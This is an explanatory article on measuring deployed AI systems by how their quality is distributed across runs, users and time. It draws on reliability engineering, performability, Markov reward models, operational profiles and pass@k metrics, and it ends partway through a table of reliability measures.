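# Evaluating deployed AI systems by the distribution of their quality over time

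## What a single score leaves out

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as a chatbot that answers customers, an agent that writes code or a tool that summarises medical notes. Most published evaluations of such systems use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The evaluator runs the system on every task, scores each response (often 1 for solved and 0 for not solved) and reports the average. People then use the system for months or years on tasks that nobody chose in advance, and its quality varies between attempts, between users and from week to week. An evaluator can keep that variation in the result by reporting the distribution of quality, which is how often each level of quality occurs over a period of use.

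Suppose three assistants, A, B and C, each answer 1,000 requests a week for ten weeks and each get 500 of the 10,000 wrong, so all three score 95%. A's errors fall at random across the whole period. B makes no mistakes for nine weeks and gets half of its requests wrong in the remaining one. C's errors all fall on people who write in Portuguese, who send 1,000 of the 10,000 requests and get a wrong answer half the time.

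| | A: scattered errors | B: one bad week | C: one badly served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Score in the worst week | about 94% | 50% | about 94% |
| Score for Portuguese writers | about 95% | about 95% | 50% |
| Chance that 20 requests in a row all succeed | 36% | 90% | 90% |

The last row (for a random user who sends all 20 requests in one week) shows that A is the worst choice for a long job in which every step has to be right, even though it has no bad week and no neglected group. B's owner should find out what happened in its bad week, and C's owner should fix or withdraw the Portuguese service. A's owner has no particular week or group to investigate and may have to check every answer.

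### What the score is an average of

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, calls a question or problem a test item and an attempt at it a trial. A benchmark score averages over items and trials while the set of items, the date and the configuration stay fixed. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompt, tools, settings and serving software.

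So the score measures how one configuration did on those items at that time. It doesn't show whether a failed request will succeed on a second try, whether the service works as well in Portuguese as in English, or whether its quality next month will resemble last month's. It also counts all errors equally, whether the system returned a table in the wrong format or deleted a company's database. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, though they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

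### Three kinds of variation

Quality can vary between runs of the same task. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software usually picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one model in the same configuration. The overall index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a run from that average) of only 0.94. Yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Another 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

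The researchers had picked a mid-range model because it was likely to expose such variation, so half is probably a high figure. Ten locally run models were steadier on *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how reliably language models operate particle-physics software. In 231 of 280 model-task pairs (82.5%), all five runs gave the same pass or fail result. In both tests the average stayed steady even where individual results did not, because tasks that flipped from pass to fail tended to offset tasks that flipped the other way.

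Two systems with the same steady average can fail in quite different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same researchers, explains that an owner can identify and deal with a fixed set of failing tasks, but can do nothing so specific about failures that change from run to run.

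Chance affects scores most on small test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, reports three runs of each benchmark that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. On one set of 100 questions, though, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points, so a single run could easily put the weaker of two similar models ahead.

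Quality also varies between users and contexts. People differ in their language, subject and phrasing, and in the documents and tools they connect. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent may handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". Psychological testing has long distinguished this kind of variation from variation between runs, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. It separates sampling stability from perturbation stability, and a model can have either without the other. Sampling stability means that a model's choices vary little across separate runs of the same prompt, while perturbation stability means that they vary little when the tester changes details of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

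Real scores can coincide as those of A, B and C do. In NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question and less between attempts at the same question, while the reverse was true of the logic problems. A developer who wants to improve the table results should look for the hard questions, but on the logic problems it may be enough to ask several times and take the majority answer.

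The remaining kind is variation over time, which can come from a change in the system or in its use. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed 26 experts about assessing AI systems that change, and traced the changes to accidents, updates and systems designed to go on learning. They cite the grocery service Instacart, whose model for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products dropped from 93% accuracy to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. The property company Zillow lost $304 million and closed its house-buying system in November 2021, after an algorithm that nobody had adjusted to a changing market overvalued the houses the company bought. Machine-learning researchers call the underlying problem distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was developed or tested and those in which people use it.

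Repeating a benchmark on a schedule catches part of what a single score misses. *GardenBench* (2026) kept the cost of a full run below $50 to allow daily runs, and gave the same model the same prompt at the same time on different days. A daily test can reveal that the system has changed, but a fixed set of tasks doesn't reflect changes in users' requests. It would therefore have missed Instacart's drop, which came from a change in shoppers' behavior.

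### Describing a distribution

The quality distribution records how often each level of quality occurs. Assistant B's weekly distribution has nine scores of 100% and one of 50%, so its mean, or average, is 95%. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes fall. For example, 5% of outcomes lie below the 5% quantile, and half lie below the 50% quantile, or median. B's median is 100%, higher than its mean. Ten weeks are too few to locate a 5% quantile, but with a hundred weeks it would lie near the fifth-worst score. The tail consists of the rare outcomes at the bad end of the distribution, which for B is the single week at 50%.

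Which problems show up depends on how the evaluator groups the results. Grouped by week, C looks almost exactly like A, with every score close to 95%. Its problem appears only when the evaluator groups the same 10,000 results by language, which is impossible if the evaluator never recorded the language.

The standard error measures how far a mean would typically move if the evaluator repeated the measurement on a fresh sample. The usual formula is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by √n, where n is the number of scores. For scores of 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.95, the standard deviation is √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.218. The standard error is then about 0.22 percentage points with 10,000 requests and 2.2 points with 100.

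That formula holds only if the results are independent, and B's are not, because a wrong answer in the bad week makes the next one likely to be wrong too. If whole weeks go well or badly together, B's record is effectively only ten observations. The standard deviation of its ten weekly scores is 15.8 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 5 points, about 23 times the first figure. Expecting B's next ten weeks to average between 94.5% and 95.5% would be badly overconfident.

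NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The same average can estimate both, but the uncertainty differs. The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the selection of questions adds no error when only those questions matter. Some pairs of models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the set, and the requests that reach a live service may differ from them.

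### The model and the system around it

Benchmark tables usually list models rather than the systems people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions in academic papers, laws and standards and finds that most leave the boundary between the two unclear. It proposes that a model consists of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the plan of calculation that uses them). A system is the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The distinction can matter in court. In a Chinese case cited in the paper, judges held the developers of the application AlienChat, not the maker of the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because the application's own components had elicited it.

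The quality of an AI system over time depends as much on the parts around the model as on the model itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, although no component appears to have failed in isolation. The serving software can also lower quality while the model's name stays the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models can keep running but perform less well because of bugs, wrongly formatted prompts or quantisation, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. In 2025, infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence applies only to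 the exact configuration tested, and that after any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow, the owner should retest whatever the change affects.

### Reliability and availability

Engineers who build power supplies and aircraft have long described performance over a period of time. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *reliability* (2015) as the ability to work as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. NIST's framework for managing AI risk uses the same definition. A score of 95% describes performance under the test's conditions and doesn't specify a period of time.

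As a measure, reliability is a probability. Electropedia writes R(t) for the chance that an item performs as required from the start until time t. The vocabulary allows time in operating cycles as well as in hours, and for an assistant the natural cycle is one request. If A fails on each request with probability 0.05, independently of the rest, its chance of getting through n requests without an error is

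R(n) = 0.95ⁿ.

A user of B who sends all n requests in one randomly chosen week has nine chances in ten of a perfect week and one in ten of a week in which half the answers are wrong:

R(n) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ.

For n = 1, both formulas give 0.95, the benchmark score, but they differ from n = 2 onwards. At 20 requests, A's figure is 36% and B's is 90%, as shown in the table. At 100 requests, A's is below 1% while B's is still 90%.

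Availability is the share of time in which a system is in working order, which Electropedia (2017) calls the *availability factor*. A service that is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month has an availability of 99.5%. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes availability, which is readiness for correct service, from reliability, which is continuity of correct service. A service that drops out for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time but fails 24 times a day.

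Both measures treat a system as either working or not working. Electropedia notes that availability considers only two states, up and down. B fits neither state in its bad week, when half of its answers were right. Its availability over the ten weeks was 100% if "up" means that the assistant responds, or 90% if a week of 50% counts as down. Neither figure shows that B was partly working that week. Avižienis and colleagues do allow for a degraded mode, in which a partly failed system still offers slow, limited or emergency service. Performability puts numbers on such cases by giving the probability that performance over a stated period falls in a stated range.

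Performability comes from fault-tolerant computing, a field that developed in the 1970s to build machines that keep running when parts break. Reliability engineering is older and contributes the practice of defining failure before counting failures. Machine-learning research on distribution shift deals with systems whose inputs are whatever people choose to type, a problem neither earlier field faced in quite this form. Pan and colleagues argue that the older methods still apply to AI once engineers reinterpret their terms. For example, a repair may be a retrained model or a stricter permission. Exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, may be counted in tool calls, as a car maker would count miles.

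## Defining quality over a period of use

John Meyer's *Performability* (1992) traces the concept of performability to two ultra-reliable aircraft control computers that the C.S. Draper Laboratory and SRI International were developing for NASA in the 1970s. If faults reduced a computer's capacity, it could drop tasks, starting with the least critical, and continue with the rest. By the end of a flight, it might have completed all of its tasks, most of them or only the essential ones. Meyer devised a way to assign a probability to each of these outcomes.

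### What separate measures miss

Engineers had usually evaluated performance and dependability separately. Performance meant the quality of service while the system had no faults, and dependability covered the risk that service would fall below its specification. Meyer uses a telephone network to show what both evaluations can miss. In this example, quality of service is the share of incoming calls that the network completes over a busy period, and the network fails if that share drops below an agreed threshold.

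Suppose the threshold is 90% and the network completes 98% of calls when nothing is broken. In half of all busy periods, a faulty switch cuts that share to 92%. The performance figure is still 98%, because it excludes periods with a fault. Reliability is still 100%, because 92% is above the threshold. Neither figure shows that callers lose 8% of their calls instead of 2% in half of the busy periods.

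A telephone network can also fail when every part works, because congestion alone may block calls. Meyer therefore points out that a reliability calculation for the network has to cover more than faults. A reliability calculation for an AI assistant has to do so too.

### Periods, outcomes and states

Meyer's definition starts from a total system, which comprises the object system (the computer or network under evaluation) and its environment, including the workload and any faults from outside. The evaluator chooses a period of use, T, and a quantity, Y, that summarises performance over the whole of T. Nobody knows the value of Y in advance, so it is a random variable. Its possible values form a set A, the accomplishment levels. Performability is then

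Perf(B) = P[Y ∈ B],

the probability that Y falls in B, where B is whatever part of A interests the evaluator, such as all values from 90% up.

Calculating that probability also requires a base model and a capability function. The base model, X, describes how the state of the total system changes over time and how likely each history of states is. The capability function maps each history to a value of Y.

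| | Meaning | Telephone network | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Period of use | One busy period | A 30-day month |
| Y | Performance over all of T | Share of calls completed | Share of requests resolved |
| A | Values that Y can take | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| X | State at each moment | Which switches work, and how heavy the traffic is | Normal or degraded, day by day |
| Capability function | Rule from a history of states to Y | Add up the calls completed along the way | Average the daily shares |

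Reliability is the special case in which Y equals 1 if the system gets through T without failing and 0 if it doesn't. Meyer at first also assigned a worth to each outcome, but he separated worth from probability in late 1976, so performability describes only how likely each outcome is. Two customers can then agree on how often bad months occur and still disagree about how much a bad month harms them.

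In engineering, graceful degradation means that a system keeps as much of its performance as it can when it loses parts. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) explains that in machine learning the term instead means limiting the drop in a model's performance under distribution shift. For example, a drone surveying a disaster might recognise that an area is flooded without being able to tell what kind of land is under the water. A passive approach would have the drone give that partial answer or report its uncertainty, while an active one would retrain the model on the new conditions.

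A deployed assistant can degrade in either sense, because a search tool goes down or because customers start asking about an unfamiliar product. Performability can handle both because its base model includes the environment. Meyer expected software to be particularly challenging because its performance degrades only through design faults, and the effect of those faults is extremely sensitive to the conditions of use.

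### Markov reward models

The most common base model is a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the present state. In continuous time, each possible move has a rate. A component that fails at a rate of λ per hour has a 1 − e^(−λt) probability of failing within t hours, so a rate of 0.001 per hour gives about a 1% chance of failure during a ten-hour flight.

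A Markov reward model adds a number to each state, the reward, for how much useful work the system does per unit of time while in that state. The total over T is

Y = ∫ r(X_s) ds,

where r(X_s) is the reward in the state occupied at time s. Dividing by the length of T gives the average performance.

*Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (Hoque, Ait Mohamed and Savaria, 2017) used such a model for reprogrammable chips in spacecraft, where cosmic radiation can flip bits in a chip's memory and disable part of a circuit. In one example, a circuit with two adders and two multipliers finishes a calculation in three steps. If it loses a multiplier, a controller can reschedule the work on the remaining parts, which then take four steps. The rewards are therefore 1/3 and 1/4 of a calculation per step. Rewriting the memory from a clean copy at intervals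 repairs the circuit. Engineers usually protect such chips with spare components, but the analysis showed that rescheduling plus regular repair can sometimes be the better choice. Calculating reliability separately would not have revealed that trade-off.

The reward can be an average over many small events. Meyer's *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability* models a computer with several processors and defines Y as the share of arriving tasks that it processes. With two processors, no waiting room and tasks arriving at the rate that one processor can handle, the standard queueing formula gives a share of 0.8 while both processors work and 0.5 after one has failed. If the failure comes four hours into a ten-hour period, Y is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

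Using one average per state is reasonable if tasks arrive far more often than the state changes. At one task a second, 36,000 tasks arrive in ten hours, so random variation between individual tasks largely averages out. A busy AI service also handles thousands of requests between state changes.

The expected reward is easy to calculate by multiplying each state's reward by the share of time the system is expected to spend there and adding up the results. Meyer noted that earlier work on reward models had, as far as he knew, calculated only this expected value, whereas performability requires the whole distribution of Y. The distribution is harder to find because the times spent in different states depend on one another. For example, if a computer has two working processors for all ten hours, it spends no time with only one.

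### A month with good and bad days

Suppose that an assistant resolves 95% of requests on a normal day and 65% on a degraded day. After a normal day there is a 0.02 chance that the next is degraded, and after a degraded day there is a 0.18 chance that the next is normal. The assistant handles the same large number of requests every day, so the month's score is the average of the daily scores. If d of the 30 days are degraded, the score in per cent is

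Y = (95 × (30 − d) + 65 × d) / 30 = 95 − d.

Each degraded day costs exactly one point, and a month falls below 90% if it has six or more of them.

If day 1 is normal, the chance that day t is degraded is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^(t−1)). This chance is 2% on day 2 and 3.6% on day 3, and it levels off at 10%. The expected number of degraded days in a 30-day month is 2.5, so the average month scores 92.5%.

To get the distribution, the evaluator keeps track of the state and of the number of degraded days so far. Write N(t, d) for the probability that day t is normal and that d degraded days have occurred by then, and D(t, d) for the same with day t degraded. Each new day follows from the one before:

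N(t+1, d) = 0.98 × N(t, d) + 0.18 × D(t, d)

D(t+1, d) = 0.02 × N(t, d−1) + 0.82 × D(t, d−1)

A spreadsheet can do the calculation, which starts with N(1, 0) = 1 and takes 29 steps. Adding N(30, d) and D(30, d) gives the probability of d degraded days in the month.

| Degraded days | Month's score | Share of months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 55.7% |
| 1 to 5 | 90% to 94% | 26.5% |
| 6 to 10 | 85% to 89% | 11.6% |
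| 11 or more | 84% or lower | 6.2% |

About 18% of months fall below 90%, although the mean is well above 90%. More than half of months have no degraded day, so an evaluator who watched the assistant for one month would most likely see a steady 95% and learn nothing about the degraded state.

A steady assistant that resolves 92% of requests every day has a mean half a percentage point lower than the first assistant's. At 1,000 requests a day, it resolves 150 fewer requests in an average month, but it never falls below 90%. The first assistant is better for an owner who wants as many requests resolved as possible, while the steady one is better for an owner who would lose a contract after a month below 90%.

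Much of the risk comes from degraded days clustering. A degraded spell lasts 5.6 days on average, so a single spell is often enough to bring a month below 90%. If the same 2.5 expected degraded days fell independently, only about 3.5% of months would drop below 90%. An evaluator who knew the share of degraded days but not how they clustered could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of five. The owner can reduce the number of bad months by detecting and recovering from each problem faster, even if problems start just as often.

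### What the evaluator has to write down

These results mean little until the evaluator has decided what to score and for how long. Different choices can make the same assistant look acceptable or unacceptable, so the evaluator should write them down before seeing the results.

The unit that receives a score can be a single response, a whole task or a session with a user. If a customer's problem takes five requests and every answer has to be right, the chance of success is 0.95⁵, or 77%, on a normal day and 0.65⁵, or 12%, on a degraded day (assuming independent errors within a day). Scoring whole tasks therefore makes the degraded state look far worse than scoring single responses, which shows a drop from 95% to 65%. Units of use are often more informative than units of time. Meyer credits M. D. Beaudry with replacing mean time to failure by mean computation to failure, which accounts for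 how much work a degraded computer does before it stops.

The score also depends on whose experience it describes. The steady assistant always resolves at least 90% of the tens of thousands of requests that the whole service receives in a month. A customer who sends only 50 requests a month is more affected by chance and will see fewer than 90% resolved in about 21% of months. With the other assistant the figure is about 20%, so this customer would hardly notice the difference between the two, although the service's owner has a clear reason to distinguish them.

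Whether the assistant meets a quality standard can depend on the length of T. Suppose the owner will accept at most a 10% chance of an average below 90%. Over a month, the assistant fails this test because the chance is 18%. Over a year that starts on a normal day, it passes with a chance of about 9%, because good stretches have more time to make up for bad ones. Even in that year, about two and a half months, on average, will fall below 90%. If T is a single day, one day in ten falls well below 90% in the long run. The right length depends on how users experience the service. A customer who needs help this week doesn't benefit from a good annual average, but a company that uses the assistant to work through a yearly backlog may care only about the total. Owners make the same choice when they set service targets and error budgets, which specify how much failure they will tolerate in a given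 period.

The definition should also include the starting state, because a month that begins on a degraded day has a 54% chance of ending below 90%, three times the chance for a month that begins on a normal day.

Accomplishment levels need similar care, because the choice of a single threshold can decide which assistant ranks higher. At 90%, the steady assistant wins because it always meets the target, while the other misses it in 18% of months. At 93%, the order reverses because the steady assistant never meets the target and the other does in 69% of months. Reporting several levels, or the whole table above, shows how the result depends on the threshold.

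Failure is harder to define for an AI system than for a telephone switch. Software reliability engineering, which developed at Bell Labs from the 1970s, offers a useful starting point. In an article for StickyMinds, John Musa, one of the field's founders, defines a failure as any departure of a system's behaviour from what users need, and distinguishes it from a bug, the software defect that causes it. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* recommends counting failures per natural unit, such as a telephone call or a page of output, because customers care directly about those units.

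For an assistant, the definition has to settle borderline cases. If the assistant passes a difficult request to a human colleague, some owners will count that as a failure and others as a sensible precaution. An unauthorised refund is more serious than an unresolved request, so it should have its own Y, such as the number of unauthorised refunds in a month, with zero as the only acceptable level.

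### The operational profile

The remaining choice is the mix of work. Suppose an assistant resolves 97% of billing questions and 85% of technical ones. If it receives four billing questions for every technical one, it resolves 94.6% overall. If technical questions rise to half, the overall rate falls to 91%, even though the assistant is as good at each kind of question as before.

Musa calls the mix the operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes it as a quantitative characterisation of how people will use a system. *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996) dates the idea to a 1987 book and explains that it was originally meant to make tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use.

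In practice, a profile lists everything the system does for its users, with a probability for each item. The StickyMinds article illustrates this with Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T service that forwarded phone calls and faxes. Fax calls made up 17% of use, so testers gave them 85 of the 500 test cases. They also adjusted for critical operations, because a rare operation can still do great damage. Musa advises teams without usage data to look at earlier releases, similar products or the business case for the new product, and argues that a rough profile is much better than none.

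A prediction of quality can be wrong if the operational profile in testing differs from the one in use. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a team that used an operational profile to test a large industrial system and predict its quality in the field. When the reliability measured in beta testing, a trial with outside users, differed from the prediction, the team attributed the gap to differences in the profile and changed its test process.

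Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, measuring reliability over a stated number of future tasks under a given operational profile. Their method groups tasks in a hierarchy, so results on Python programming also inform the estimate for C++. It then weights each type of task by how often users request it. A Python developer and the model's vendor can therefore get different reliability figures from the same test results, each correct for its own mix of tasks.

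The list of operations is less clear-cut for a language model than for Fone Follower. StickyMinds advises testers to divide each operation's inputs into classes that are processed the same way, then draw from those classes with equal probability. Free text doesn't come in such classes, because two billing questions may differ in language, length and tone, and the model may handle one well and fail on the other. An evaluator can choose finer categories, but each will then contain fewer examples. Once a product has users, evaluators can avoid the problem by sampling whole requests from real use.

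A definition that includes all of these choices might require that, in a 30-day month that starts normally and has last quarter's mix of requests, the probability that the assistant resolves at least 90% of requests is at least 0.9. The assistant in the example does not meet this requirement, because its probability is 0.82.

### How well the method fits AI systems

Little work applies performability by name to AI systems. The closest work models reliability using some of the same mathematics. For example, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies Markov chains to language-model agents. Whether the older theory fits a deployed AI service therefore has to be judged mostly by argument, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

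The evaluator often can't see the system's state. A processor in Meyer's model tests itself and reports a fault, but a language model that has become worse may go on answering in the same confident tone, so the evaluator has to infer its state from graded answers. Suppose a grader marks 20 answers a day and calls the day degraded if four or more are wrong. In the example above, that rule would misjudge about 4% of degraded days and 1.6% of normal ones. Even this low rate of false alarms would make degradation appear to start nearly twice as often as it does, because real degradation begins after only 2% of normal days. A smaller drop in accuracy, from 95% to 92%, would be hard to detect from 20 answers.

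A hidden Markov model deals with this by treating the state as unknown and estimating it from the whole sequence of results. Four errors in one day are probably bad luck if the days before and after were perfect, but they probably reflect a worse state if they fall in the middle of a bad week. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applies such a model to language models that perform a series of tasks in one continuous session. The hidden state represents the condition of the interaction, which may worsen as errors and irrelevant text accumulate. Each state has its own probability of success for each type of task, and the researchers choose the number of states by how well the model predicts results that weren't used to fit it. Experiments on four datasets with Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model suggested that ignoring the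 dependence between tasks may make reliability estimates overconfident.

That is evidence for hidden states within a session, but it doesn't establish that a service moves between a few distinct states over weeks or months. The states also have no predefined physical meaning, so a fitted model may put certain days in a "bad" state without showing whether the cause was a software bug or an influx of difficult customers. The owner needs to know the cause before trying to fix the problem.

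An assistant's quality also has several dimensions, including accuracy, speed and safety. Meyer warns that measuring each separately can miss dependencies between them. Suppose accuracy and speed are each acceptable in 90% of weeks. Both are acceptable in 90% of weeks if their bad weeks coincide, but in only 80% if they never do. Performability can account for these dependencies because Y can be a pair of numbers, with B the set of pairs in which both are good enough. Y can also be the share of requests that received a correct answer within ten seconds. The evaluator still has to decide how much accuracy is worth a second of waiting, because the mathematics does not determine it.

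The Markov assumption can also change the result a great deal. In the example, a degraded spell that has lasted ten days is as likely to end tomorrow as one that began today. In real incidents, that chance can depend on how long the spell has lasted. Staff may take a few days to find a bug and then remove it at once, or a problem that nobody notices in the first week may go on for months. Suppose that degraded spells start as often as before but always last exactly five days. It then takes two spells to bring a month below 90%, which happens about 8% of the time. If every spell lasts exactly six days, one is enough, and the figure rises to 38%. The average spell in the original example lasts 5.6 days, which is between these two lengths.

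*Performability Analysis Using Semi-Markov Reward Processes* (Ciardo, Marie and colleagues, 1990) extended a method for finding the distribution of performability to semi-Markov processes, in which the time spent in a state can follow any distribution. Simulation is even more flexible. The evaluator can draw incident lengths from the service's own log, add a weekly cycle of demand, simulate 100,000 months and count the bad ones. Meyer's framework allows for simulation as well as formulas, though ordinary simulation takes too long when the outcome of interest is very rare. Both methods need more data than a log with only three incidents provides.

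The hardest objection to answer is that AI services are updated during the period. An aircraft computer keeps much the same design throughout a flight, but an AI service may change its model, prompt or tools several times in a quarter, and each change can alter the states, the transition rates and the rewards. Meyer describes phased models, which divide T into consecutive phases with a different process in each. An evaluator could start a new phase at every update. This works well for explaining a past quarter, but for the next one the evaluator would need transition rates for versions that don't exist yet. It may be better to treat updates as events in the base model. If 3 of the last 40 updates lowered quality, the evaluator might give each future update a 7.5% chance of doing so. The resulting model describes the service and its owner's habits rather than any particular configuration,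 and it assumes that future updates will resemble past ones.

An evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions by calculating Y for every past month and reporting the results as they stand. This empirical distribution needs no states or transition rates, and it includes whatever clustering, memory and updates occurred. It is also easier to explain. *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Aircraft Computing Systems*, an evaluation for NASA by Hitt, Bridgman and Robinson, found that performability took significantly more time to learn and understand than fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how component faults combine to cause a system failure.

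Judging a service by its monthly quality takes a long time because each month provides only one measurement. If every month had an independent 18% chance of falling below 90%, a service would still have a 9% chance of getting through a whole year without a bad month. Calculating a new 30-day average every day adds little information, since consecutive averages share 29 of their 30 days.

A model makes better use of a short record because every day contributes to its estimates, but those estimates can still be very uncertain. Suppose an evaluator has observed 200 normal days, four of which were followed by degradation. The best estimate of the daily risk is 0.02, as in the example, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.05. Across that interval, the predicted share of months below 90% ranges from 5% to 43%, even if the recovery rate is known exactly. With a record of that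 length, the evaluator should report this range, the estimate of 18%, and the actual scores of the few months observed so far.

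## Measuring variation between repeated runs

An evaluator can measure variation between runs before release by giving the system the same tasks several times, whereas each monthly score takes a month to observe. The results show whether a failed request is likely to succeed on a second try, and how likely the system is to complete a long series of requests without a mistake.

### Why the same task gives different results

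Part of the variation comes from the weighted random draw that picks each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

Repeated runs at temperature zero often give different answers. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding 4 again gives 1,000, because each step rounds back down, but adding 8 at once gives 1,010. Rabanser and colleagues list this effect among the causes of variation at temperature zero, along with the number of requests a server processes together and the scheduling of parallel calculations on its chips. Both of these can change the order of the additions.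 The resulting difference is tiny, but it can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

An agent's results can also vary because a web page has changed since the last run or a search tool times out. In tests of customer service, another language model often plays the customer, and its replies vary too.

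### Running the repeats

The evaluator should fix the configuration, restore all files and databases before each run, and start a fresh session so that no run has access to another's work. It is better to spread the runs over the day, because runs that all take place within a few minutes will not show the effect of server load. To find out how much of the variation comes from the tools, the evaluator can record the tools' responses once and replay them in later runs.

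Rabanser and colleagues allowed up to three retries when the connection to a model failed temporarily. That is reasonable when testing the agent's behaviour, but an evaluator of the whole service should count those failures because users will also meet them.

With a fixed number of runs, repeating tasks means testing fewer of them. Suppose an evaluator can run a system 500 times, and it succeeds in 80% of runs. If every task has the same 80% chance of success, the standard error of the average is 1.8 percentage points whether the evaluator runs 500 tasks once or 100 tasks five times each. If the system always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, repeats add nothing to the estimate of the average, and the standard error with 100 tasks is 4 points. Running more tasks is therefore better if the evaluator wants only the average. But running each task once can't distinguish between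 these two cases.

Running each task five times is enough to describe a system's performance on a set of tasks, but not to show that it is reliable on any one of them. A system that fails a task one time in twenty will still pass all five runs 77% of the time.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can produce several programs and keep one that passes the tests. pass^k suits a service that has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time.

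If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates either metric for each task and averages over tasks. The two systems from the budget example have the same average but very different results over eight attempts.

| | Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do |
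|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

When failed tasks are retried, the system in the left-hand column eventually completes almost all of them, while the other system completes none. Reporting only pass@8 would make the left-hand system look nearly perfect, and reporting only pass^8 would make it look nearly useless. Raising the benchmark's average to the eighth power gives 17% for both systems, which is wrong for the other system.

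Nobody knows p exactly, so the evaluator has to estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded. Imagine picking k of the n runs at random. The share of possible picks that contain only successes estimates pass^k, and the share that contain at least one success estimates pass@k:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and it is zero if k is larger than n. If four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in the observed rate inflates its square. The estimators need at least k runs per task, so estimating pass^8 from five runs requires an assumption about how the attempts relate to one another.

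### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of this kind. They surveyed engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided reliability into four dimensions: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They measured these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
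|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between runs in their mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
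| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected tool faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with altered data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, among tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
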